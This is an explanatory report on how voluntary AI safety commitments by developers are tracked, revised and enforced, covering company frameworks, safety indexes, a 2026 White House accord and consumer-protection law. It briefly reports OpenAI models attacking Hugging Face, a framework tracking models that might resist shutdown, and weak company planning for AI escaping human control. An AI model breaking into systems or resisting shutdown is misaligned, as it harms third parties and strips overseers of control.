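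Reviewers can also judge the same programme differently. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bounties because they found that the company had extended them to model issues. OpenAI may have changed its rules in between, or the reviewers may have defined model issues differently. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so loosely worded that even a bounty with large gaps arguably met it.

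The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. The researchers searched for actions since the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report within about six months of making a promise, stating what they did to keep each part of it and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. The second claim would be hard to verify, but a company that had changed nothing could not claim otherwise without lying.

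### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The promises companies made at Seoul in May 2024 were easier for outsiders to check than the White House commitments, because each company had to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later.

| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024, before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
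| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI (draft only) |

By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a framework had done so, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu were among those that had not. The burst of frameworks in February 2025 suggests that the deadline motivated companies that wanted to be seen meeting it. xAI said it would finish its draft within three months, missed that date, and published a final version in August.

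A published framework can still be weak. In July 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI scored companies' risk management, looking at how they identify risks, decide what level is acceptable and assign responsibility. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, all of which SaferAI rated weak. Low scores were likely, because SaferAI holds the companies to the standards of older industries such as aviation, which had decades to work out what to measure. But the companies had promised to define intolerable risks, and a framework with a vague threshold doesn't keep that promise.

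Companies and critics can also disagree about whether a promise has been broken. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its first safety details about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had described the early release as experimental and said it was keeping its promises. But members of the public could already use the model, so the parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the promise, though perhaps not its wording.

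### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy already had a similar provision in a footnote. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, Anthropic would add little to it. It promised in that case to press the US government for regulation.

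One objection is that every framework could become as weak as the weakest one. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both. Each can truthfully say that it added little to the risk.

There is a case for the clause, though, because it can deter a rival from dropping its safeguards. Suppose developer B would gain 10 by dropping its safeguards while developer A keeps them, because B would reach the market first. If both drop them, neither gets ahead, and each loses 5 from the greater danger. If A promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, B gains 10 by dropping its own, but if A promises to keep them only as long as B does, B expects to lose 5 and has a reason to keep them. This only works if A can see what B is doing and B believes in the danger, since a developer that thinks the risk is exaggerated would see no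 loss in a race without safeguards.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

A company can also rewrite its framework without waiting for a rival.

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added the clause about rivals and stopped tracking mass persuasion as a severe risk under the framework | Mostly looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security had to withstand | Looser |
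| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation, and models that might resist being shut down | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to halt training if its safeguards were not ready | Looser |

Some revision of these promises is reasonable, because nobody knew in 2023 what the models of 2026 would be able to do. The timing of the changes is more informative than their number. Anthropic relaxed its security standard about a week before it released the first model that had to meet the standard. The stricter version may have been impractical, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that changes just before it takes effect.

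Anthropic explained its February 2026 policy change by saying that if it paused alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe. It divided the policy into what it would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic was being honest about what one company can achieve, but the change also ended the field's best-known promise to stop under certain conditions after less than two and a half years.

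Anthropic's revision came within two months of SB 53 taking effect in California. The law lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had endorsed the law and gave competition as its reason for the revision, but other companies have the same incentive.

Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

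### Two indexes of company behaviour

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies about twice a year. The institute chooses what the panel grades. It works to reduce extreme risks from technology and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

| Edition | Companies graded | Best overall result |
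|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, C |
| July 2025 | 7 | Anthropic, C+ |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, C+ |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, ahead in five of six areas |

The ranking of the top companies has hardly changed, and the weakest area is still planning for AI that could escape human control. No company got better than a D for it in either 2025 edition, and Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry was still failing to deal with "existential" threats. According to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), the summer 2026 edition also found companies reversing their bans on military work and abandoning red lines.

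The panel criticised even Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". One was a reported link between its technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Krishan writes that Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision. If so, Anthropic kept its promise, though most people who read that it had red lines on military use would probably have expected them to rule out more.

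The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much developers disclose. It has 100 indicators covering how a developer built a model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | About 40 |

The rise in 2024 came after the researchers began asking developers to submit information, and some disclosed things they had never published. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and changed the list of companies. That year IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Such a wide gap suggests that low scores are mostly a choice, although IBM's business customers ask for this kind of information.

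The transparency index and the study of the White House commitments both found that companies disclose too little. These findings are not fully independent, because Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both projects and the study borrowed the index's method.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Duball and many lawyers and policy writers call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four parts had no dates until December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force.

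| Part of the accord | First deadline | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | An internal team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team exists, but not whether anyone listens to it |
| Give the staff who oversee models enough power | A timetable for controls by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether there is a timetable; the standards are internal |
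| Accept assessment by third parties | An auditor hired by 31 December | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| Have an independent board committee review progress | A meeting by 31 January, as an aim | Perhaps whether the committee met |

Wang and colleagues recommended that promises be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in the first two respects, since it has dates and covers only companies that build very powerful models or the chips they run on. But public verification has become harder. In 2023 companies promised to publish reports on their models, while under the accord a committee of the company's own board reviews internal reports, so a researcher repeating the 2025 study on the accord would have much less to read.

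Nobody has announced a penalty for missing the dates either. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies will probably meet the December deadlines anyway, because hiring an auditor is cheap for firms of this size and missing a date agreed with the White House would be embarrassing.

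The signatories don't present the accord as complete. According to Duball, Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

A report on OpenAI published the same day shows why the second part matters. Duball, citing The New York Times, writes that the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models for months before the models attacked Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. Some OpenAI staff had seen the problem but lacked the power to make the company act on it, and an outsider can't confirm from a public announcement that they have that power now.

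### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, the day after the White House published its deadlines, King Charles III hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles for AI. The principles came from a meeting he had called in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and from the confidential talks that followed, run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that organises policy discussions.

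According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse quotes them as calling on developers to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presents them as a response to "existential risks".

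It isn't entirely clear which companies have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), instead names companies whose staff helped develop the principles, which doesn't necessarily mean those companies agreed to follow them.

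The principles have no deadlines, and the foundation says their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". It hopes people will use them to judge choices and ask the right questions. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would have to turn the principles into practice, which means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life. Most companies struggled with the same work after they published their own principles in 2018.

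The Dumfries House text could still be useful in an argument. At the launch, George Osborne of OpenAI said the company had a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". If OpenAI later shortens its tests to catch up with a rival, critics can quote him.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

A company that breaks a public promise risks court-ordered payments as well as embarrassment from critics. Under US consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. States have similar laws.

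The law works best against specific claims. IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, advertised it as free of gender and racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and IntelliVision agreed to stop making such claims unless it had done proper tests. If it had written only that it "strives for fairness", the commission would have had a much weaker case.

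Investors have similar protection. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they did not. Their claims were about technology rather than ethics, but the same rules would cover a company that falsely told investors it had an external safety auditor.

Courts usually don't hold companies liable for failing to live up to general statements of principle. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its standards of business conduct, and its share price fell. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because a code of ethics is aspirational and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. Courts would probably treat most of the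 AI principles published since 2018 the same way.

| Statement | Could it support a deception claim? |
|---|---|
| "We believe AI should benefit everyone" | Almost certainly not |
| "We aim to have an independent committee review our safety work" | Only if the company never intended to |
| "An outside auditor tests every model before release" | Yes, if it is false and customers or investors rely on it |

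On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. A court could find the word "safe" too vague to count as a factual claim, or it could decide that parents reasonably took it to mean something definite. The states' case will be stronger wherever OpenAI described a particular safeguard that didn't work.

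State enforcement matters more when the federal government is reluctant to act. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC. In December 2025 the commission had cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. But it still has some part in overseeing AI. According to Stan, Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines.

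Companies that sell shares to the public take on a further risk, because investors who buy in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. The warning gives the company some protection, since investors can't easily complain about a danger it had disclosed.

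Some lawsuits don't depend on a public promise. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped bring a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, using a California law against breaking into computers. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted on their own. If they win, a developer could be liable for a break-in regardless of any security commitments in its framework.

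Lawsuits over broken promises give companies a reason to say less, because specific statements are easier to sue over. A developer's lawyers may advise it to write "aim" instead of "will", or to leave out the details of its testing. The ten companies that published nothing about how they protect their model weights scored zero in the 2025 study, but no customer can sue them for describing their security falsely.
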